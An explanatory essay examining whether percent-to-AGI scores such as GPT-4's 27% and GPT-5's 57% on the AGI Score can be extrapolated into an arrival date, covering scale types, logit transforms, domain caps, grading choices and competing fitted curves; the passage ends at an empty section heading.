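# Extrapolating percent-to-AGI scores into arrival dates

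## What a percent-to-AGI score is, and what turning it into a date assumes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with the general cognitive ability of a human. A percent-to-AGI score is a number from 0 to 100 meant to show how much of the way to AGI has been covered. The best known comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which puts GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023, at 27% and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, at 57%. Many readers infer from these two scores that 100% must be a few years off. This is straight-line extrapolation, which assumes that a score keeps rising by the same number of points a year.

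Hendrycks and 32 co-authors build their AGI Score from ten abilities worth 10 points each. Two percentages from OpenAI executives are defined more loosely, and nobody outside the company can recompute them. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in an April 2026 interview, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, that by his own definition he was "basically like 70-80% there". In August, Mark Chen, the company's research chief, put the figure at 80% in *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, a *TIME* profile by Heath (2026), according to a Chinese summary by 董, *OpenAI押注Astra*.

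People want dates from these numbers for practical reasons. For some years a declaration of AGI would have had contractual consequences between OpenAI and Microsoft, though *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) relays Brockman's remark that the trigger is gone. Governments have a more lasting reason. It takes years to draft a law, pass it and hire people who can enforce it, so work on a rule meant to bind before AI crosses some threshold has to start years ahead. A ministry can use a date like 2029 to decide whether to start this year or in five years, but it can't decide that from a score of 57%. This is why the conversion is so tempting and why it matters if the conversion is wrong.

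To get from the percentage to the year, a reader has to grant all of the following:

- There is one path to AGI, and it has a fixed length.
- Equal steps in the score are equal steps along that path.
- The pace holds.
- The scoring stays the same from one system to the next.
- 100% is the event that people care about.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold.

### Equal steps

Psychologists have long recognized the problem with equal steps. In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens sorted scales of measurement into four kinds, two of which matter here. An ordinal scale ranks things without giving the distances between them. On an interval scale, equal differences in score stand for equal differences in the thing measured.

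Take a runner who finishes 30th in a spring race and 20th against the same field in the summer. The runner has improved, but it would be rash to pencil in 10th place for the autumn, because the next ten runners may be a few seconds faster or several minutes faster. Finishing places are ordinal. Now take a pan of water on a steady flame that goes from 20 to 40 °C in two minutes. Two more minutes will bring it to roughly 60, and here the extrapolation is sound, since Celsius is an interval scale and each degree takes about the same amount of heat. (It would be unwise to carry on to 120.)

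Equal steps on a percentage scale don't necessarily represent equal amounts of what it measures. A ten-point gap in IQ, for example, can mean different things at different places on the scale. The AGI Score comes from the same tradition of testing. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted its abilities equally to reward breadth, so 10 points of mathematics count as much as 10 points of long-term memory storage. Equal weighting is a reasonable choice for a definition, but it isn't evidence that the two abilities take equal time or effort to build.

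Many researchers average and subtract ordinal scores anyway, often without serious error. On many school tests, the total score rises almost linearly with the underlying ability in the middle of the range, but not near the ends. If the steps between scores are only slightly unequal, a forecast based on them will be only slightly off.

### Floor, ceiling and the logit

Every percentage score has a ceiling, above which improvement no longer shows, and a floor, below which it does not yet show. GPT-5 has reached both in parts of the AGI Score. It has all 10 points for mathematics, so no later model can score higher there. 董 recounts that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI showed 16 agents running its Astra model splitting up a research-level mathematics problem and assembling a proof, but this could not add a point to a domain that was already full. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 for long-term memory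 storage, so nobody can tell from the scores whether the newer model had come any closer.

Statisticians have a standard way of stretching a bounded score so that it has no ends. If p is the share of successes, written as a number between 0 and 1, then

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)),

the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. At 50% the logit is zero. It grows without limit as the score nears 100% and falls without limit as the score nears 0.

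| Step in the score | Logit before | Logit after | Size of the step in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 11% | −4.595 | −2.091 | 2.504 |
| 50% to 60% | 0.000 | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| 89% to 99% | 2.091 | 4.595 | 2.504 |

Each row is a gain of ten points, but the steps near the ends are about six times as large as the one in the middle. Counting failures shows why. Going from 50% to 60% removes a fifth of a system's failures, while going from 89% to 99% removes ten out of every eleven.

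The logit has a theoretical justification too. In 1960 the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model of testing in which the logit of the chance that a person answers a question correctly equals the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. If that model holds and all the questions are equally hard, someone whose ability rises by the same amount every year gains the same number of logits every year, but their percentage score follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, quickly in the middle, and slowly again near the top. A straight line drawn through the fast middle stretch would reach 100% much too early.

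A straight line on a logit scale never reaches 100%, because the logit of 1 is infinite. A forecaster therefore has to pick a stopping point below 100%, and the choice substantially affects the arrival date. At a constant rate in logits, going from 95% to 99% takes more than half as long as going from 50% to 95%.

The logit is a doubtful fit for the AGI Score. Rasch had in mind one ability tested by many comparable questions, whereas the AGI Score adds up ten separate abilities, each with its own floor and ceiling. GPT-5's total of 57% is near the middle of the scale, but the model is at the ceiling in mathematics and in reading and writing, and at the floor in memory storage. Applying the logit to the total does not reveal these extremes.

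### A steady pace and a steady ruler

Even with a perfect scale, drawing a straight line to a date assumes that AI improves at a constant speed, and the field's history gives little reason to expect that. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, recounts how two unfavourable government reviews, among them Britain's Lighthill report of 1973, led to sharp funding cuts, and how a second "AI winter" followed the boom of the 1980s. Brockman, by contrast, told Kantrowitz that AI is in an early phase of "takeoff", in which developers use AI to improve AI and so work faster and faster. He has an obvious interest in the claim, but the mechanism is plausible. A straight-line forecast is therefore right only if progress neither slows down nor speeds up, or if the two effects roughly cancel out.

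Turning the score into a date also assumes that the measurement stays the same from year to year. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their score as a collection of well-specified tasks rather than a dataset, and anyone can assess a system by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This makes the definition more robust, since a company cannot reach 100% by training a model on one known set of questions, but it makes scores from different years harder to compare. If testers in 2027 use harder questions than testers did in 2025, the score may stall while the systems improve, and a reader who sees only the totals will mistake this for a slowdown.

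*A Definition of AGI* takes its list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed over a century of testing. That testing doesn't cover the later, AI-specific decisions about how to adapt the tests to machines, how to weight them, and how to certify a result. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) separates these discretionary decisions from the theory and argues that anyone who publishes a verdict on AGI should disclose them. An executive's estimate has no scoring method to hold fixed, and Brockman described deciding where to draw the line as closer to a vibe than to science.

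### Whether 100% is the event

The AGI Score defines 100% as AGI, meaning an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues do not test physical skills, and they say that the score does not directly predict automation or how AI spreads through the economy. OpenAI's charter, by contrast, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A labour ministry probably cares more about when AI will meet the charter's definition, and a system could meet either definition well before the other.

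The day AGI arrives may also be hard to notice. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Brockman welcomed the world to the AGI era (Fried 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). At the same briefing he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", as Siegler notes, and suggested that people might identify the moment only in hindsight. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, observes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who first rallied around the term, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point".

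Some consequences will come before the score reaches 100%. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, judged Astra to be only "proto-AGI" but argued that it could still make the assumptions underlying schooling obsolete. If that is right, a school board that plans for the year the score reaches 100% is planning for the wrong year, even if the forecast of that year is exact.

### One path, and the first-step fallacy

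A driver can say they have covered 57 kilometres of a 100-kilometre road because someone measured the road. Nobody has measured the distance to AGI, and progress towards it may have more than one dimension, in which case the distance left depends on the route taken. Musser treats the level of intelligence and its generality as separate dimensions, with a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow and the first large language models as general but barely articulate. The "Levels of AGI" framework, which Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 and which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) summarises, also separates depth of performance from breadth. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) condenses the ten abilities of the AGI Score into two cognitive dimensions, where a single percentage would need one.

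The length is also partly a choice. The same paper points out that the taxonomy behind the score lists 16 broad abilities, of which Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six as physical or sensory. There are good reasons to drop these from a test of disembodied software, but the same model would get a different percentage if all 16 were counted.

The deeper objection is that early success may not be progress towards the goal at all. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a persistent critic of AI research, used Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's term "first-step fallacy" for the assumption that it is. In Dreyfus's account, people in the field picture themselves "inching along" a continuum with AI at the far end, so they count even a trivial improvement as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. Mitchell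 restated the argument in 2021, and her examples include the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and the language model GPT-3, each hailed at the time as a step towards general AI.

The monkey example satisfies nearly every other condition on the list. Height in metres is an interval scale, the monkey may climb at a steady pace, the tape measure does not change, and everyone agrees on what would count as landing on the moon. The forecast still fails because trees have a limited height and reaching the moon takes rocket engines. No change of scale, including a logit transform, therefore answers this objection.

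The AGI Score partly avoids treating progress toward AGI as a continuum. A model that improved only at mathematics would stop gaining at 10 points, and the zero for memory storage shows that an ability is missing. But adding the ten scores together treats progress as a continuum again, because the total can rise from 27 to 57 even if no one knows how to supply the missing ability.

One counterargument is that measured trends in AI have often continued past the points where people predicted they would stop. Mitchell's examples of optimism include both a clear failure and a forecast that did much better. Herbert Simon said in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and he was badly wrong. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, said in 2008 that AI would pass human level in the mid-2020s. Mitchell listed that forecast in 2021 as part of a wave of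 optimism about deep learning. By late 2026 serious people were arguing over whether it had come true, which is about as well as a forecast made 18 years ahead can be expected to do.

Dreyfus named common sense as the unexpected obstacle on the supposed continuum, and Mitchell still regarded it as a barrier. Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 full marks for it, 2 points out of 2. But Mitchell warns that researchers name tests after the skills they hope to measure, and a system can pass the test without having the skill. The warning is fair, but it is harder to rely on now. In the 1960s a critic could cite almost anything a child does as something machines lacked, while a critic today has to name a particular ability and explain why the methods that supplied the others will not supply this one.

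The strength of the reply depends on the trend. Brockman told Kantrowitz that improvement had continued with every release, but that is an insider's claim, not a measurement. A long trend that has continued through several changes of method is decent evidence that the pace will hold a while longer. It is weaker evidence that the path leads to AGI, since the monkey also gains height steadily until it reaches the last branch. The published AGI Score has only two data points, both from models by the same company, and a straight line fits any two points, whatever the real trend is.

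## How the AGI Score of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5 was reached

Graders reached both scores by working through a long exam that holds an AI to the standard of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the AI with one such adult rather than with the combined expertise of all of them, so an AI could score 100% without knowing both tax law and heart surgery.

A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the exam, which is a higher standard than having a degree. Full marks for inductive reasoning, for example, require a score at or above the 90th percentile of the human population on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a puzzle test in which the candidate works out the rule behind a grid of shapes. Many graduates would score below 100%, if only because of the competition mathematics.

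### Ten domains from a theory of human abilities

The abilities tested come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built the theory by giving many different tests to many people and applying factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who remember digits well also remember lists of words well, the two tests probably draw on a shared ability. The result is a hierarchy with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and narrow abilities such as spatial scanning below those. Since about 2000, nearly all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give one-to-one have been based on the theory, explicitly or implicitly.

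Hendrycks and colleagues turned ten of the broad abilities into domains worth 10 points each and divided each domain into parts worth 1 to 6 points. They weighted the domains equally both to reward breadth and because they did not want to guess which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, skill at unfamiliar problems predicts results on most other cognitive tests, which would justify weighting it heavily, but that correlation may not hold for AI.

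| Domain | Parts and their points | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading 3, writing 3, English usage 3 | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 | 0 | 7 |
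| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, vision 4, across the senses 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, gist 3, exact recall 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding made-up facts 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perception 4, generation 3, reasoning 2, spatial scanning 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech sounds 1, speech recognition 4, voice 3, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 | 0 | 6 |
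| Speed | Ten simple tasks, 1 each | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The 30-point gain was spread unevenly across abilities. On-the-spot reasoning contributed 7 points, and mathematics and auditory processing 6 each, while memory storage, memory retrieval and speed contributed none. At least 12 points came from handling images and sound: 4 in visual processing, 6 in auditory processing, and 2 in the parts of working memory that involve pictures. The GPT-4 in the table works with text only, although OpenAI gave GPT-4 users image input later in 2023.

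The domains also overlap. Following a film requires hearing, vision and working memory, and several of the speed tests use images, which GPT-5 processes slowly. One engineering advance, such as fast video processing, could therefore add points in several domains.

### Marking mathematics

Each of the five parts of mathematics is worth one point for rudimentary ability and a second for proficiency. The levels refer to American exams. The SAT is a college entrance test, and AP Calculus AB and BC are university-level courses that pupils take at school.

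| Part | First point | Second point | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Calculations with numbers of up to five digits | Simple word problems | 2 | 2 |
| Algebra | SAT level | School competition level | 1 | 2 |
| Geometry | SAT level | School competition level | 0 | 2 |
| Probability | SAT level | Undergraduate calculations | 1 | 2 |
| Calculus | AP Calculus AB | AP Calculus BC and calculus with several variables | 0 | 2 |

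In a sample question for the second probability point, an airline has taken 12 bookings for a 10-seat plane. Seven passengers are certain to come, and the other five each have a 50% chance of coming. The plane has too few seats if at least four of those five come, which happens in 6 of the 32 equally likely cases, or 18.75% of the time.

For three of the parts, the rules specify a benchmark (a fixed public set of questions) and a pass mark. A model earns both arithmetic points if it scores more than 95% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and further checks give no sign that it memorised the answers or fails when the wording changes.

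Pass marks like this make the score move in jumps. The clearest case is avoiding made-up facts, where a model earns 4 points if it gives false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. There is no partial credit, so cutting the rate from 50% to 6% would gain nothing, while cutting it from 6% to 4% would gain all 4 points. Similarly, a model earns 2 points for visual reasoning if it exceeds 80% on each of five benchmarks, one of which tests reading clock faces. In visual perception, a model gets 2 points for proficiency at one of five tasks and 4 for all five, so the second, third and fourth tasks add nothing.

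### Why both models score zero for memory storage

Long-term memory storage is the ability to learn something new and remember it days later. Four of its points are for linking previously unrelated things, such as a face and a name, or a procedure and its name. Three are for remembering the gist of stories, films and past conversations, and three are for exact recall of things like a phone number, a set of words or a diagram.

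In one test the grader gives the model a new 3,000-word story with interlocking plots, lets 48 hours' worth of other experience go by, and then asks about the characters and their motives. In another, a user mentions a change in weight and a week later asks for a body mass index calculation, to see whether the model uses the new figure. (It isn't obvious what counts as 48 hours' worth of experience for a chatbot, so a grader has to decide how much text to put in between.)

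In every test, the grader switches off external tools and the questions come in a new session. Training sets a language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Whatever the model picks up during a conversation is only in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, and a new session begins with a fresh one. Under these rules, GPT-4 and GPT-5 can't carry a new memory from one session to the next, so they score zero, as would a better model of the same design.

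Hendrycks and colleagues suggest one design that might pass, a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as new experience comes in.

### How much the grader decides

The exam specifies tasks rather than one set of questions, so Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat passing a benchmark as necessary but not sufficient for earning the points. They advise graders to reword questions or find similar new ones, since companies sometimes train models on material very close to the tests. Other tasks have no pass mark. For example, to decide whether to award 2 of the points for voice, a grader listens to the model read sentences aloud and judges whether it sounds natural.

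They accept that graders will differ. Other people can publish their own estimates, and readers can judge whether the marking seems reasonable. But the margin of error is unknown, because nobody has reported how far two independent graders would disagree about the same model. When the Center for AI Safety, where Hendrycks works, introduced the definition in its *AI Safety Newsletter #64*, it put GPT-5 at 58%, one point above the paper's current figure.

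### Capability contortions

The zero for memory storage depends on a rule about workarounds, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to make up for a serious weakness. For example, someone who wants a model to know a large codebase can paste it into the context window every time, using working memory in place of long-term memory. A developer whose model makes up facts can connect it to a search engine so that it looks facts up instead of remembering them.

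Their objections are mostly practical. Long contexts take a lot of compute, can overload the model's attention, and fail on tasks that need context from days or weeks of work. Search hides two faults. The model can't reliably recall what it learned in training, and it has no memory of its own experience that it can update. They also warn that people who mistake a contortion for real breadth may misjudge when AGI will arrive.

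Roughly, the rule lets a strength earn points in its own domain but not in others. Models can use search for one point's worth of questions about current affairs, since they can't know from training who took office last week. GPT-5's better handling of long texts also counts towards its reading score, because some reading questions concern whole documents.

Step-by-step reasoning is hard to reconcile with this. Many models now write out intermediate steps before answering, which improves their answers to logic problems. That could be described as using fluency with text to get around a weakness in logic, which would make it a contortion like the others. Yet the graders ran GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, which lets it reason at length when a question seems to need it, and gave it 7 points for on-the-spot reasoning. Heavy use of computation can't be what defines a contortion, because long reasoning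 also requires a lot of computation.

A broader complaint is that switching off parts of a system presupposes that a mind is a single self-contained thing, as a human mind more or less is. A future AI might consist of a model, a search index and a file store that are each unimpressive alone but together do the work of a capable colleague. People could live alongside such a system for decades and treat it as generally intelligent without it ever scoring 100%.

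Hendrycks and colleagues have a reasonable general answer. They want to find out whether a system has the underlying abilities, and a test that permits workarounds can't show that. Psychologists likewise don't let people use notebooks in memory tests, even though many adults rely on them in daily life. The exam also penalizes long reasoning in one domain, speed, where time spent thinking about a simple question lowers the score. One could add that a model produces its reasoning from its own weights, while a search engine supplies information that the model may never have had.

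That last distinction explains the treatment of search but not of long contexts, which are also part of the model. Where to draw the line is partly a choice. This line works well for diagnosing what a model lacks but less well for deciding whether AGI has arrived, since an employer will care about what the whole system can do.

The choice of what to allow during testing also affects the score. If the graders left search on during the test for made-up facts, and this brought GPT-5's rate below 5%, the total would rise by 4 points to 61%. If they also let the model keep a file of notes between sessions, the total could rise by up to 6 more points, to 67%, because six of the ten points for memory storage are for tasks that mostly involve text, such as recalling a story or applying last week's procedure. A ban on step-by-step reasoning would put the 7 points for on-the-spot reasoning at risk,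 and the total could fall from 57% to 50% even with no loss in mathematics.

These figures are limits derived from the scoring rules, not measurements. GPT-4 would probably benefit from a file of notes too, so a new rule could change both scores. Still, the same model could score 50% or 67% depending on the rules, and that 17-point difference is more than half the gap between GPT-4's and GPT-5's scores.

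### Cautions from Hendrycks and colleagues

Hendrycks and colleagues say the total could mislead. For example, a system could have an AGI Score of 90% but score zero on long-term memory storage, a form of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend reporting a system's ten domain scores as well as the total.

"A Definition of AGI" also compares a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. The AGI score is a sum, though, so a missing part lowers it by at most 10 points, however badly the system needs that part. Other ways of averaging would lower the score more for a zero, and the paper accepts that different weights could be reasonable. But its abstract gives the two totals without the profiles, and the totals are what people quote.

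They also caution that the tests' coverage is limited. The examples are in English and reflect one culture, and the current affairs questions lean towards the United States. The knowledge tests sample only some subjects. For instance, top marks in exams on any two of physics, chemistry and biology earn both science points.

### The June 2026 audit

In June 2026, an outside paper, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, audited six approaches to defining AGI. It rated each one high, partial or low on five criteria to judge whether independent people could use the definition to settle if a given system is AGI. The definition behind the AGI Score got high marks for being testable, requiring breadth, and specifying whom the AI must match. It got partial marks for stability, because the weights and the memory conditions could change, and for its position on autonomy, because it doesn't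 state whether performing well when prompted is enough. No approach did better, and only François Chollet's, which defines intelligence as efficiency at learning unfamiliar tasks, did as well.

The audit is less favourable about who checks the result. Hendrycks and colleagues certify scores on their own exam, with no outside verification or appeal, and have not disclosed a procedure for revising it. The audit found no documented financial interest in the verdict among them. It also notes that questions that measure an ability in people may not measure the same ability in a machine.

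These marks call for some caution, because a single researcher chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and nobody has yet repeated the exercise. They also rate how well a definition settles a dispute about one system, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that a definition meant for predicting AGI's arrival would need other qualities, above all a tie to a measurable trend. High marks are therefore no evidence that the AGI Score rises in a way that supports extrapolation.

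### No official score after GPT-5

No model after GPT-5 has an official AGI Score, including GPT-6 Astra, the model with which OpenAI announced the AGI era. In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Later writers have had to keep using the 2025 figure. Todd, for example, uses it in *Do we already have AGI?* when weighing how close current systems are to AGI.

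In late 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100% was unlikely within a year, because much remained to be solved in memory and in avoiding made-up facts. By August 2026 most of that year had passed, and there was still no newer score to check the prediction against. An outsider could score a newer model, but the difference from GPT-5's score would reflect both the model's progress and the new grader's judgement.

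## The straight line through 27% and 57%, worked through

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023 and GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about 2.4 years apart. Over that period the AGI Score rose by 30 points, or 12.5 points a year. GPT-5 is 43 points short of 100. If s₁ is the earlier score, s₂ the later one and T the time between them, the remaining wait on a straight line is

T × (100 − s₂) / (s₂ − s₁) = 2.4 × 43 / 30 ≈ 3.4 years,

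which ends in the middle of January 2029.

This date is a reader's inference. Hendrycks and colleagues don't give it, but published commentary encourages it. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (2025), Khoja, who helped design the score, and Hiscott describe GPT-5 as "roughly halfway to AGI". *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) likewise treats the rise as passing the halfway mark towards human-level proficiency. A reader who takes "halfway" literally can calculate an arrival date from the two scores and the models' release dates. Similar reasoning from other data is common. For example, *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, from the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, extends several trends to an AI "digital worker" by the early 2030s.

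### Ten lines instead of one

The total is the sum of ten domain scores, so each domain has its own straight line through its two scores. These ten lines add up to the line for the total, so they sum to 100 in January 2029.

| Domain | GPT-4 to GPT-5 | Its line in January 2029 | Capped at 10 | Its line reaches 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 to 9 | 10.4 | 10 | January 2028 |
| Reading and writing | 6 to 10 | 15.7 | 10 | Already there |
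| Mathematics | 4 to 10 | 18.6 | 10 | Already there |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 to 7 | 17.0 | 10 | August 2026 |
| Working memory | 2 to 4 | 6.9 | 6.9 | October 2032 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 to 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 to 4 | 4 | 4 | Never |
| Visual processing | 0 to 4 | 9.7 | 9.7 | March 2029 |
| Auditory processing | 0 to 6 | 14.6 | 10 | March 2027 |
| Speed | 3 to 3 | 3 | 3 | Never |
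| **Total (before rounding)** | **27 to 57** | **100** | **73.6** | **Never** |

The straight line reaches 100 by putting mathematics at 18.6 points out of 10 and reasoning at 17. Five domains exceed their maximums by about 26 points in total, which offsets the shortfall in the other five. The scoring rules don't allow this, and it would make little sense even if they did. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) gives the example of an AI doing legal research, where a high score on quantitative work does not make up for a citation that can't be traced. Similarly, extra skill at calculus doesn't help a model remember last week's meeting.

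With each domain capped at 10, the total is about 74 in January 2029. After that, only vision and working memory keep rising, and the total reaches its maximum of 77 in October 2032. The other 23 points are in memory storage, memory retrieval and speed, whose lines are flat.

The general rule is that a sum of capped quantities does not keep the slope of its past. If domain i starts at aᵢ and gains bᵢ points a year, the total after t years is

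S(t) = Σ min(10, aᵢ + bᵢt).

The total score's slope is the sum of the bᵢ for the domains still below 10. When a domain reaches 10, its bᵢ drops out of the sum, so the slope can only fall. Reading and mathematics supplied 10 of the 30 points gained between 27% and 57%, and both were full by August 2025, so from that date the total rises at 8.3 points a year, down from 12.5. The rate falls to 5.4 when reasoning reaches 10 and to 2.9 when hearing does.

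As some domains reach their maximum scores, the total can keep rising at its old rate only if other domains start to improve or improve faster. This may well happen. A domain stuck at zero adds nothing to the total's growth until it starts to improve, and then it makes the total rise faster.

77 is therefore a poor forecast of where AI will stall. Ten lines through two points each are no more reliable than one, and models made real progress in some areas where the line is flat. Khoja and Hiscott report that on part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 43.8% in 2024 and GPT-5 scored 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. GPT-5 still got no points for visual reasoning. They also describe dramatic yearly improvements in speed at a given level of performance, but both models scored 3 in the speed domain.

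The ten domains consist of 47 separately marked parts. If each part follows its own capped line, the total stops at 68, because 32 of the 43 missing points are in parts where GPT-5 did no better than GPT-4. The same results therefore give a final score of 100, 77 or 68, depending on whether the forecaster extends the total, the domains or the parts.

For the score to reach 100% in January 2029, three domains that contributed none of the last 30 points would have to contribute more than half of the remaining 43.

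### Where the 30 points came from, and whether they can come again

Khoja and Hiscott attribute the rise mainly to image support, audio support, a much larger context window and better mathematics. Visual and auditory processing, on both of which GPT-4 scored zero, account for ten of the 30 points.

A developer can only add a missing sense once. Later models can still gain 6 points in vision and 4 in hearing, but none of the ten domains now represents a sense that GPT-5 lacks entirely. A cautious reader might therefore calculate the pace without the ten points GPT-5 gained by adding sight and hearing. That leaves 20 points in 2.4 years, and the line then reaches 100% in October 2030, almost two years later than before.

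An exact repeat of the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would add at most 14 points. Mathematics and reading are already at their maximum scores. Reasoning gained 7 points but has room for only 3 more, and hearing gained 6 but has room for only 4. Vision, working memory and general knowledge could each repeat their whole gain. The total would be 71 at the start of 2028, 16 points below the straight line's 87. Those 16 points would have to come from improvements that were not part of the earlier progress.

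Leaving out the points for sight and hearing may be too strict, because long-term memory could bring a similar jump. If a developer found a way to give a model durable memory, a single release might raise the memory storage score from zero to several points. Khoja and Hiscott think this will take a breakthrough, but not one that reshapes the whole field. One-off gains may therefore recur, but we can't predict when from the slope of the past total.

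The gain was probably uneven in time as well. Reasoning and mathematics together contributed 13 points, and Khoja and Hiscott count the first reasoning models, introduced by OpenAI in 2024, as a breakthrough. If most of those 13 points came from such models, they came in the second half of the period, and 12.5 points a year is an average over a slow stretch and a fast one. The two published scores can't confirm this because they cover only the start and end of the period.

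*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) includes a breakthrough of this kind in its forecast. It models AI capability as a base component combined with a reasoning component, each with its own growth curve. Within that model, S-shaped curves fitted the existing data much better than exponential ones. The evidence is fairly weak, because there were few AI models to fit and a close fit to past data doesn't guarantee a good forecast. But if the split is right, further growth depends on another breakthrough as large as reasoning. A reader who extends the AGI Score's line is likewise assuming that such breakthroughs will keep coming at the recent rate.

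### The same two scores in logits

On the logit scale, which stretches the ends of a percentage, GPT-4's 27% becomes −0.995 and GPT-5's 57% becomes 0.282. The difference is 1.276 logits in 2.4 years, or 0.53 a year. At that rate:

- 95%, or 2.944 logits, comes after another 5.0 years, in August 2030.
- 99%, or 4.595 logits, comes after another 8.1 years, in September 2033.
- 100% never comes.

The straight line reaches 100% in January 2029, when the logit line is at 89%. Few people could say whether a score of 95% or 99% should count as AGI, but requiring 99% instead of 95% delays arrival by three years on the logit line and by about four months on the straight line.

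### Two points fit any curve

A straight line has two adjustable numbers, its starting height and its slope, and two data points fix both exactly. The same is true of any curve with two adjustable numbers, as long as it can pass through both points.

| What stays constant | Score in early December 2026 | Reaches 95% | Reaches 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score grows by 37% a year (exponential) | 86% | March 2027 | May 2027 |
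| The score gains 12.5 points a year (straight line) | 74% | August 2028 | January 2029 |
| The score gains 0.53 logits a year | 73% | August 2030 | Never |
| The missing share shrinks by 20% a year | 68% | May 2035 | Never |

All four curves pass exactly through 27% and 57%, yet their dates for 95% are more than eight years apart. Nothing in the scores favors one curve over another. Statisticians normally judge a fit by how far the data scatter around it, and they use that scatter to estimate the forecast's margin of error. Each curve here has two adjustable numbers and only two points to fit, so there is no scatter, and the margin of error is unknown rather than zero.

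One more official score would do little to distinguish the straight line from the logit line. A result near 70% for a December 2026 model would be strong evidence against the exponential, but the other two curves are only a point apart at that date, and two careful graders could easily differ by more than that. Even at the start of 2028, the gap is only about four points.

There is no third score, and results from other tests of newer models can't supply one, because they can't be converted into points on this test. For example, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed GPT-6 Astra against a long list of proposed tests. It found evidence on several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but the model had not been directly evaluated on others.

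Extending the curves back to mid-2020, when OpenAI introduced GPT-4's predecessor, GPT-3, gives a rough check. The straight line gives a score of about −7%, which is impossible, and the shrinking-shortfall curve gives a much lower one. The logit line gives 8% and the exponential 11%, both of which are believable. GPT-3 has no official AGI Score, but it would surely have earned some points for general knowledge and writing.

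The January 2029 date depends on the straight line holding for more than three years after its last data point, but the line fails less than three years before its first. That failure suggests that the pace of 12.5 points a year applies to only part of the scale. The line could still hold until 2029, since a score can rise slowly from its floor and then steadily for years.

A longer record of scores would help, but old tests can't easily provide one. When the research group Epoch AI compared the generations of GPT, it found that most of the benchmarks on which GPT-3 had a non-trivial score were saturated before GPT-5 came out. The easiest way to add points to the graph would be to grade GPT-3 and the models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the AGI Score's own tasks.

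### How much a grading error matters

The 58% first announced for GPT-5 seems to come from an error in its working memory score. In a version of the paper with that total, Hendrycks and colleagues gave the model 5 points for working memory in the summary table, but the parts in the detailed table add up to 4. With 58%, the line rises 31 points in 2.4 years and has 42 to go, so it reaches 100% in early November 2028, about two months sooner than with 57%.

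The scores determine both the distance left to 100% and the pace of progress. An extra point for GPT-5 shortens the distance and steepens the line, which makes the arrival date about ten weeks earlier. An extra point for GPT-4 flattens the line and makes the date about six weeks later. A one-point error therefore matters little, but larger errors add up. If the graders scored GPT-4 five points too high and GPT-5 five points too low, the correct line would reach 100% in November 2027. If they made the opposite errors, it would reach 100% in May 2031.

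Five points is a reasonable allowance. If GPT-5 had earned the four all-or-nothing points for avoiding made-up facts, the line would reach 100% in May 2028. The choice of curve adds further uncertainty.

### A summary of pace

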